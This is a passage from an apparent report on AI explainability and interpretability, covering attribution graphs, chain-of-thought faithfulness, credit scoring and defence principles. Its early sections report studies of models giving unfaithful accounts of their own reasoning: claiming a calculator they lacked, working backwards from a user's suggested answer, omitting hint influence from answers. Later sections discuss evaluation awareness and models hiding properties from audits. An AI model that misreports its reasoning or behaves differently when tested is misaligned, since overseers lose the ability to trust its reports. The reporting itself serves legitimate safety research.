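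The interventions mostly had the effects the graph predicted, including which digit would change, but the graph did not reliably predict the new digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path collapsed and the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself. The same pattern would give 92 when the final 9 was suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

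Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition-table feature in texts that contain no visible sum. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the feature is specific to one memorised sum.

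They also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, for rough size and last digit, so the reply described the method taught in schools, not the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but to do arithmetic through adjustments to its parameters that nobody wrote down.

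The model's account is fluent, and its arithmetic is correct. In the ISO/IEC terms from the first section, it is a justification because it supports the answer, but not a rationale, because it doesn't identify what caused the answer. The tests in the previous section would be unlikely to reveal this. Changing 36 to 37 should change the answer to 96 whether the model carries digits or combines parallel paths, so comparing inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two methods as long as the model adds correctly.

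### When the reasoning comes before the answer

The model generated its explanation of the addition after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Language models also generate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The model predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so they are more likely than a later explanation to be faithful to how it reached the answer.

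A model's written steps sometimes match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed.

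In a third version, the user claimed to have calculated a final answer of 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so that its later steps would lead to 4. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote steps that led to those. To someone reading only the written steps, the model would have seemed to confirm the user's answer independently.

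### How often written reasoning reveals an influence

Graphs like these take a lot of work, so researchers who want to test many models usually ask them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer instead. If a model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found low acknowledgement rates in 2025, with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

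Young tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint.

| Young's measurement | Share of hint-influenced cases in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency | 35.5% |
| Hints that invited the model to agree with someone | 53.9% |
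| Keyword count in the thinking text | About 87.5% |
| Keyword count in the visible answer | About 28.6% |

The gap between the last two rows matters most to anyone who reads only the final answer. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically leave it out of their answers. Part of the gap may also arise because thinking text typically runs to thousands of tokens and has more room for a relevant keyword. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and found that the thinking and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best performer in Young's test. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans and write the refusal letters, the applicant would probably see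 only the answer.

These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary greatly with the kind of hint. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All these models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those systems.

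The problem also arises without artificial hints planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on ordinary prompts and found signs that some answers came from biases tied to the form of a question, with the written reasoning built to support those answers. A model could produce a similar pattern by recalling different facts each time, but several further checks pointed to rationalisation.

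Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, developed a measure that doesn't need a planted hint. They map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure how far the model's prediction of each step really depends on the steps before it. This total dependence, D, has two parts:

D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ adds up how much each step, and the final answer, depends on the earlier steps that logically support it. D₁ adds up their additional dependence on other earlier steps. The unfaithful share is D₁/D. For example, if step 4 follows from step 2 but the model would have written step 4 differently without step 1, the extra influence of step 1 counts towards D₁. In mathematical and multi-step factual problems, greater unfaithful dependence in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether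 it was correct. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning produced it, as the addition case also suggests.

None of these tests measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process, so they use different stand-ins for it, which can disagree. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit explanations that language models give of themselves, partly because the models lack access to the processes behind their outputs and partly because asking for an explanation may change the decision.

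Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't mirror the computation. That seems right when the reasoning openly describes a forbidden plan, but a lack of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is safe.

### Testing released models

By late 2026, at least one leading company had made interpretability part of its model testing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for that model, includes experiments on evaluation awareness, meaning the model's internal representations of the current conversation as a test. A model with such representations might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so the testers inhibited them and examined how the model then behaved in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct.

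Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a broad assessment of a newer and more capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the techniques, the testers used a sparse autoencoder whose features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and identified which features helped cause the model's behaviour.

Features are awkward for this kind of work. Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many about matters such as syntax. A natural language autoencoder avoids much of this difficulty by translating an activation into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild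 the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

The method helped Anthropic's staff find a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

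The team also used it to look for evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's written output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test but in under 1% of real conversations.

These descriptions can be wrong, sometimes including details that were not in the text, such as a particular king when the text only referred to his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means. In one check, they took the description of an activation from a half-written poem, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, converted the edited description back into an activation and used it to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

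### How much of a model researchers can explain

No one has reliably measured how much of a large model's behaviour researchers understand. Narrower measurements suggest that they are missing a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

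Ameisen and colleagues took a small 18-layer model and replaced its blocks of neurons with transcoder features, without the error terms. After they excluded the easiest cases, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. In one representative graph, features accounted for 80% of the inputs to the most important parts, and error terms supplied the rest. The figure was 61% on a stricter measure, which gives higher scores to complete explanations from the prompt to the output. An intervention had similar effects in the original and the replacement one layer later, but the effects diverged further with each layer. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another.

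The newer verbal descriptions are incomplete too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations at one layer. Always guessing the average would score 0%, and a perfect reconstruction would score 100%. The score measures how much of the numerical pattern the text preserves, not how much of the model's behaviour anyone understands or whether each sentence in a description is true.

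### Where simpler methods do better

Researchers have no ground truth for checking the features that sparse autoencoders find, but they can test whether the autoencoders help with a task that has a measurable result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing, in which a simple classifier uses a model's activations to predict, for instance, whether a headline came from a front page. They collected 113 datasets and compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

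On average, logistic regression did better than feature-based probes. Features gave no consistent advantage in any of the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to help most, such as when examples were scarce, one class had few examples, labels were wrong or the type of text changed. The researchers also simulated a practitioner who could pick the best method for each dataset. When data was plentiful, the practitioner chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Simpler methods could also reveal faulty data, which had at first seemed to be a strength of features.

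A similar dispute concerns steering, in which researchers hold a feature at a high strength to make a model write about a topic such as baseball. On the AxBench benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen showed in 2026 that part of the problem was poor labelling. When they used a collection of tagged forum posts to select and label the features, steering came close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model. Steering still did worse than prompting, in which researchers just ask the model to write about baseball.

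They argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. A person who only wants a text about baseball has no reason to care whether the comparison is fair. The objection is stronger in safety testing, where an investigator may be looking for something the model leaves out of its answers, or for a problem nobody has thought to build a probe for.

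### Usefulness and foundations

Two position papers from 2026 try to explain why so much interpretability research has had limited practical effect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by whether it leads to decisions and changes that would not otherwise have happened. It would assess each study by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it has tested the benefit. The discovery of the mistranslated training data does well on both criteria, because it identified something specific to fix and the researchers could confirm it in the data.

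Orgad and colleagues blame experiments on small models and artificial tasks, weak comparisons with simpler alternatives, and publication standards that reward new methods more than applications. Most methods also require access to a model's parameters and activations, which outsiders don't have for many of the most powerful systems. But they also describe successes. One group used an interpretability method to find harmful training examples for a robot and got leading results with a third of the original data. Another extracted chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. Orgad and colleagues don't want exploratory research to stop, and they accept that some of it will become useful only later.

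In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) put more weight on definitions and tests. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability and interpretability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and only 11% as including a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small sample. The researchers criticise methods that claim to help particular people, but exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

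One objection to their argument is that deep learning advanced through trial and error, well before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions measurably improved, and that explanation methods have no comparable signal. This reply is persuasive when the only test of an explanation is whether it sounds right, but less so in the addition case, where researchers used the graph to predict the effect of an intervention and could see where the prediction failed.

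Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, mostly feature attributions. About three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. But 15 of the 34 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and eight had either not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful or assumed that they were.

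## How explainability requirements and interpretability differ

An explainability requirement is a duty one party owes another, while interpretability is a property of a model and doesn't require the people who understand the model to explain it to anyone. Most other differences between the two follow from this.

| | Explainability requirement | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | The affected person, a user or a regulator | Usually developers and researchers, sometimes auditors |
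| What they learn about | A decision, or the system and organisation behind it | The computation inside a model |
| When | Before or after a decision, often on request | While developers design a model, or whenever someone studies a finished one |
| What access it needs | Often only inputs, outputs and the organisation's own records | The model's formula, or its parameters and activations |
| What counts as success | The recipient understands a true account and can act on it | People can follow the computation, or predict what changing part of it will do |
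| Who is answerable for errors | Whoever the rule names, such as the lender | Usually nobody outside the research team, unless a company relies on the finding |

Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness as independent standards of success, so a result can meet one and fail the other. They give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as the kind of finding that circuit research produces. That finding might be accurate, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features.

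COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to explain its scores. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can be easy to understand and predict a system's scores well, yet rely on inputs the system never used.

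A lender has to answer for wrong reasons in a refusal letter, even if a vendor's software produced them, but nobody has a comparable duty to get a circuit explanation right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that circuit explanations can mislead when researchers skip important validity checks, and proposes a checklist that a language model applies to the written explanation. The checklist would catch a paper that offers no evidence for its circuit, but not one whose evidence is wrong.

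Explainability requirements and interpretability may differ more for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, predicts that organisations will comply with explanation rules mainly by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool use, approvals and outcomes. They could do this from good logs. The survey says that a full mechanistic understanding of agents that work for long periods is far beyond current capabilities.

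### Four combinations

A short credit scorecard can be both interpretable and explained. To build one, a lender sorts past borrowers into groups, for instance by number of late payments, and calculates each group's "weight of evidence":

W = ln(share of all repaying borrowers who are in the group / share of all defaulting borrowers who are in the group)

Suppose 10% of the borrowers who repaid had two or more late payments, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. Then the weight of evidence, W, is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39. The lender multiplies this by a regression coefficient and a scaling factor, say 0.8 and 20, and gets about −22 points. Every applicant with two or more late payments loses 22 points, whatever else is in their file. The lender can add up the points by hand and list the largest losses in its letter to the applicant.

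Such models need not be crude. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a two-layer model that researchers built for a challenge that used FICO data. The researchers saw no need for a black box because each of the 23 inputs already meant something to a person.

If the bank uses a model with hundreds of decision trees instead, a late payment no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. The bank can still publish documentation and give reasons for its decisions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes a way to find those reasons. To measure the effect of an applicant's credit-card record, it compares the model's estimate for that applicant with the average estimate over the card records of otherwise identical applicants. This avoids the unrealistic combinations of applicant data that can distort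 SHAP. The bank can then give the borrower an explanation without anyone having followed the computation through the trees.

Now suppose the bank scores applicants with a large neural network, and its engineers find a circuit that estimates income from a postcode. When they suppress it, the scores change as they predicted, and they tell nobody outside the company. They have interpreted part of the model, but the borrower doesn't know the circuit exists. COMPAS may be a simpler example. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could follow the formula if the company published it, so COMPAS is probably interpretable to its makers and a black box to defendants.

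An undocumented black box offers neither explainability nor interpretability. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes Dutch childcare benefit cases in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. Officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and could offer no further insight.

Some models are only partly interpretable. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, start with a logistic regression and let a collection of trees correct its prediction. They then measure how much of each result comes from the part that people can follow:

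ρ = p / (p + |c|)

Here p is the regression's probability and c is the correction. A result counts as fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and as driven by machine learning if ρ is below 0.7. In survey data from four East African countries, the share of people in the opaque group was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people. The gap between people with at most primary education and those with more was 32 points, and men and women hardly differed.

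If these results held for lending, the people with the least access to banks would also get the weakest explanations. But the data recorded who had a bank account, not who repaid a loan, and the formula may create part of the gap. A correction of 0.1 gives ρ = 0.9 when p is 0.9, but only 0.67 when p is 0.2, so people who are unlikely to have an account can be placed in the opaque group even if the trees correct their results no more than anyone else's.

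### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

If interpretable models were always as accurate as black boxes, a bank would have little reason to use a black box for an important decision. Rudin calls the idea that accuracy must necessarily be traded for interpretability a myth. She criticises a graph from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units and no data behind it.

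Her strongest example is a list of three rules that a computer learned from Florida records. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors but made errors at a similar rate. A young man can read the rules, see that his age and sex counted against him, and object, though being readable doesn't make the rules fair. Human experts designed COMPAS, however, so the comparison alone doesn't rule out that the best machine-learning models would do better than the three rules.

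Rudin also argues that understanding a model can make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

Credit data offer some evidence against her. Researchers often measure a credit model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. On a Taiwanese dataset, Kanziga and her co-authors report an AUC of 0.776 for their hybrid, about 0.775 for XGBoost (a popular method that combines many decision trees) and about 0.719 for logistic regression. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, the hybrid would rank about 57 more correctly than logistic regression would. They also cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations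 of models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 over logistic regression, and a large lender would care about differences of this size.

Logistic regression is only the simplest interpretable model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. They emphasise generalised additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so the effect of a debt ratio can level off or reverse. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) reports that a method for building scorecards that can be added up by hand lost very little accuracy in many cases compared with opaque methods.

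The results also depend on what researchers count as interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a neural network so that each prediction is a weighted combination of known examples. Across 55 datasets, the modified versions came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable standard one. A bank could see which past borrowers most influenced a score, but a neural network determines which borrowers count as similar, so the model would still fail Lipton's step-by-step test.

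For credit records, the loss from using a well-chosen interpretable model is probably small, and sometimes zero, but finding that model may take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data didn't predict which one would be. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

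The argument does not extend to language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that no one knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design, and that methods applied afterwards are often the only tools available. A rule that allowed only models interpretable by design would currently exclude all large language models.

### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals go further than the laws in the third section, which let a bank use an opaque model if the bank can explain the decision.

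She also has reasons other than accuracy to prefer simple models. Someone has to enter the roughly 130 factors that COMPAS needs. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of assessments will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check three facts much more easily than 130. A wrong score can also add years to a defendant's prison sentence, but the company that sells a complicated score doesn't bear that harm, so it has too little incentive to keep the system simple.

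The ban would leave regulators to decide what "equally well" means. A lender could argue that an AUC gap of 0.01 justifies a black box, and that gap might be worth a lot of money on a large loan book. Rudin herself accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from working on useful applications. The reporting duty is easier to defend because it would produce the evidence regulators need. But given what Billa and colleagues found, a company could try one unsuitable interpretable method and report a large gap. The duty would work better if it required several methods or gave outside researchers access to suitable data.

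### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some writers on medicine think that requiring interpretability is a mistake, because patients may suffer if doctors choose a less accurate system. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports and disputes their charge that this requirement could be a "lethal prejudice". Medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Conversely, surgeons had a plausible theory for removing as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, but clinical trials eventually proved it wrong. The writers who oppose the requirement think developers should test a system for one specific use, restrict it to that use, and keep checking it.

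Both sides can cite a well-known case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Their risk was lower, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that using it to decide who needs care would have been the error. That is fair, but someone first has to notice the mismatch between the prediction and its intended use, and an interpretable model makes this easier.

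Tests can also miss a fault when the test data has the same quirk as the training data. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. It could score well at any hospital with the same equipment and then fail elsewhere. Testing at several hospitals, as advocates of testing recommend, might catch this, but only if at least one of them used different equipment.

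*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* also argues that doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that an accurate system helps nobody if doctors won't use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones. The near-zero average effect in Haag's review of experiments suggests that the gain in accuracy, at least, is unreliable. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

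Tran (2026) applies similar reasoning to government in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. She expects opacity to last because it is technically hard to remove and suits companies and states. Oversight would then have to come from certification, audits and ways to appeal, much as drug regulators rely on trials, staged approval, monitoring after sale and compensation. One weakness of the analogy is that an approved drug keeps the same chemistry, while a vendor may update a model every few weeks.

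Reliability is a weaker defence in lending than in medicine. A hospital can usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully test its model on applicants like them. Even if the model's measured error rate is 5%, a refused borrower cannot tell whether their own refusal was an error. They need to know the reasons for it to discover, for instance, that the bank has recorded someone else's debt as theirs.

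### Reasons the law recognises

Górski thinks that giving a borrower only technical explanations is "regulatory fiction": the bank formally complies, but the borrower gets nothing they can use. He bases this on the difference between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. We expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with a record of brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

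He reads the Consumer Credit Directive as requiring this kind of justification. The directive covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic, and it lets consumers state their view, which they can hardly do without arguments to answer. A SHAP share of −30 for a late payment is not an argument, but a lender gives one by saying, "Our lending rules exclude anyone with a late payment in the past year, and your file shows one in March," and the borrower can then dispute either the rule or the late payment.

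A justification also has to address whether the bank was entitled to use the reason, which feature attributions don't cover. An attribution might correctly show that an applicant's address lowered the score. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to argue that an address is relevant financial information under the directive, which could be difficult.

The danger is that a bank can justify a refusal with reasons that had nothing to do with it, as in the earlier example of a letter that mentioned the debts but not the address. Judges may rationalise too, but a bank has less excuse for giving reasons it hasn't checked, because its model, unlike a judge, can be rerun with one fact changed. The Court of Justice's words "actually applied" also suggest that the stated reasons should be the real ones. Górski's standard therefore works best as an addition to a faithful technical explanation,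 which is mostly how he presents it. He suggests that a language model, supported by a layer of logical rules, could draft the justifications. Checking their faithfulness would then be even more important, given the false statements in the machine-written letters described in the fourth section.

### Interpretability as evidence for auditors

A description of a model's internal circuits might help an auditor, though it is of little use to a borrower. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model lacks a hidden property. A model that suppresses the property whenever someone tests it can leave exactly the same record as a model without it. More thorough testing does not remove this problem, so the paper calls for evidence from inside the model as well.

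Auditors often cannot get that evidence. The paper compares the access different rules assume with the access independent auditors have. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, needs only behavioural tests. By the paper's reading, California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, implies some access to a model's internals for claims about catastrophic capabilities. Current rules don't give independent auditors enough access to check such claims.

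More access would help, but it might not be enough. Orgad and colleagues want regulators to be able to confirm that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its owner keeps some details secret. They describe this problem as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose parameters anyone can download. Finding a mechanism is much easier than ruling one out. An investigator who finds a circuit for deceiving users can suppress it and see what changes. But if they find no such circuit, they may have searched the wrong part of the model, and the methods in the previous section leave much of any large model unexplained.

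Auditors can also misuse the evidence they get. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studies audit reports that language models write using data from inside another model. It measures whether the reports rely on internal evidence that belongs to a different case. Language models are known to make this mistake, and it could make an audit look more rigorous than it is.

For now, interpretability is more useful to auditors as a source of leads than as proof of safety. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes narrower interpretability work as tractable in the near term, such as finding the circuits a model uses to follow harmful instructions. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to report what it looked for inside a model, how it looked, and what it found. Requiring a guarantee that the model contains nothing dangerous would encourage developers to make claims that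 nobody can check.

### Public support for research

Governments can also fund interpretability research rather than require interpretability, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took this approach. Breaking Defense reported that the plan acknowledges technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and says the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan called for a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. According to IAPS, a think tank, it also puts these subjects into the next national strategy for AI research.

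In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out those problems and invites university teams to propose projects for a research programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme offers universities access to powerful models and computing, which addresses one of the main obstacles that Orgad and colleagues identified.

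DARPA uses "interpretability" more broadly than this report does, to include making a system's behaviour, decisions and impacts understandable. The first problem it lists is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress, which is close to mechanistic interpretability. The second is to trace failures that emerge over many steps, without access to the model's internals. The third is to generate explanations automatically for people in different roles, and DARPA warns of fluent but unfaithful explanations that lead to too much trust. The remaining problems concern agents and AI systems that do scientific research.

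*AI Forge* is a list of questions that DARPA plans to update every six months, and it doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation. The Federation of American Scientists has gone further by proposing that federal agencies prioritize interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses. This would give vendors a commercial reason to build interpretable systems without banning the sale of black-box ones.

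## How defence principles change the requirement

Suppose software that searches drone footage for missile launchers marks a lorry as one. An analyst checks the image and agrees, a commander orders a strike, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying drainpipes. Its owner, like a refused borrower, wants to know why the system gave that result. Under the OECD's principle, everyone affected by an output should receive an answer where that is feasible and useful. Defence organisations' own principles are mostly about whether the analyst, the commander and the people who built and tested the software understand it well enough.

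The American and British versions of these principles cover office software as well as weapons, so they apply when an army turns down a recruit after a program has scored the application. The recruit is in almost the same position as the borrower, and the army has much less reason for secrecy than it does with weapons.

### What the AI Act leaves out

Much of the European law that requires banks to give borrowers reasons doesn't extend to the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor running drone software for an army. The vendor of the launcher software therefore has no duty under the Act to document it, and the lorry's owner has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

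The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The law of war limits what commanders may attack and obliges many states to review new weapons, but it has no equivalent of Article 86.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same face-recognition system to police forces and armies, the Act requires the company to document it, although the army's use remains outside the Act. A system built only for soldiers comes under the Act once a police force starts to use it. An army that buys dual-use products may therefore receive the required documentation, but the people affected by the army's use of them gain no rights under the Act. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers military recruiting software,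 since a court would have to decide whether choosing recruits is a defence purpose.

Because the law leaves this gap, defence organisations' own principles matter more in defence than the OECD's principles do in European lending, where borrowers can rely on the GDPR.

### The American and NATO wording

The US Department of Defense adopted five AI principles in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). Under the "traceable" principle, the department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, the development processes and the operational methods. This includes transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

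The principle doesn't define "relevant personnel". In the lorry case, they would presumably include the developers, the testers, the analyst and the commander, but not the lorry's owner, who isn't personnel. The memorandum mentions the American public as people whose confidence the department hopes to build, not as people it owes information.

Most of what the personnel should understand concerns the system rather than its individual outputs. An analyst could well have an appropriate understanding by knowing which images the developers used for training, how often the software is wrong and when it becomes unreliable, even if the analyst couldn't explain why it marked a particular lorry. In the terms of the loan case, the principle doesn't use the word "explain" and calls almost entirely for documentation rather than reasons.

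The American principle is stronger than the OECD's in one way, because its duty begins with development, whereas some of the OECD's clauses apply only once a system interacts with someone or affects them. If the department keeps the records the principle describes, an investigator could later find out which version of the software marked the lorry and who approved it. But the principle doesn't require anyone to share those records with the owner.

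The US Department of Defense added a more specific rule for weapons in January 2023, when it revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires the technology and data in the department's weapons to be suitably "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre, in a commentary published by the American think tank CNAS (2023), notes that this wording was new and follows the 2020 principles. He connects it with the rise of deep neural networks since the original directive.

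The phrase requires the technology to be transparent *to* the personnel but explainable *by* them, so the personnel give the explanation. It does not specify who hears the explanation. That could be a commander, a lawyer, an accident investigator or even the lorry's owner. The drafters may have meant "explainable to", but the literal wording is more demanding, because people usually need to know a system better to explain it than to follow someone else's explanation.

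The directive also requires the design to account for risks such as an attack on the wrong target or interference by an outsider. It separately requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. An operator may therefore see a simple display while an engineer elsewhere can explain the technology behind it.

NATO adopted six principles in 2021, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". Under it, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. This resembles the American wording, but it omits the explicit reference to relevant personnel and does not specify who should understand the applications. Staff are still the most natural recipients, since the principles are meant to guide how allied forces develop and use AI and help them work together. However, readers have to infer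 from this context that the principle does not cover explanations to the people affected by AI.

NATO also added a second sentence, which extends the principle to "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" at NATO or national level. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Suppose the contract for the launcher software required it to find 95% of the launchers in a set of test images. Verification would check whether it reaches that figure. The software could pass and still fail validation if it didn't help analysts examining images of a city full of lorries carrying pipes.

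The US defence principles put testing under a separate principle, "reliable". NATO also has a reliability principle, but it counts verification towards explainability as well, so an ally could offer test results as part of its compliance with a principle about understanding. Test results can show how often a system is wrong without explaining why it reached a particular decision. NATO still requires applications to be understandable and transparent, but an organisation that finds explanation difficult has an incentive to rely on the tests.

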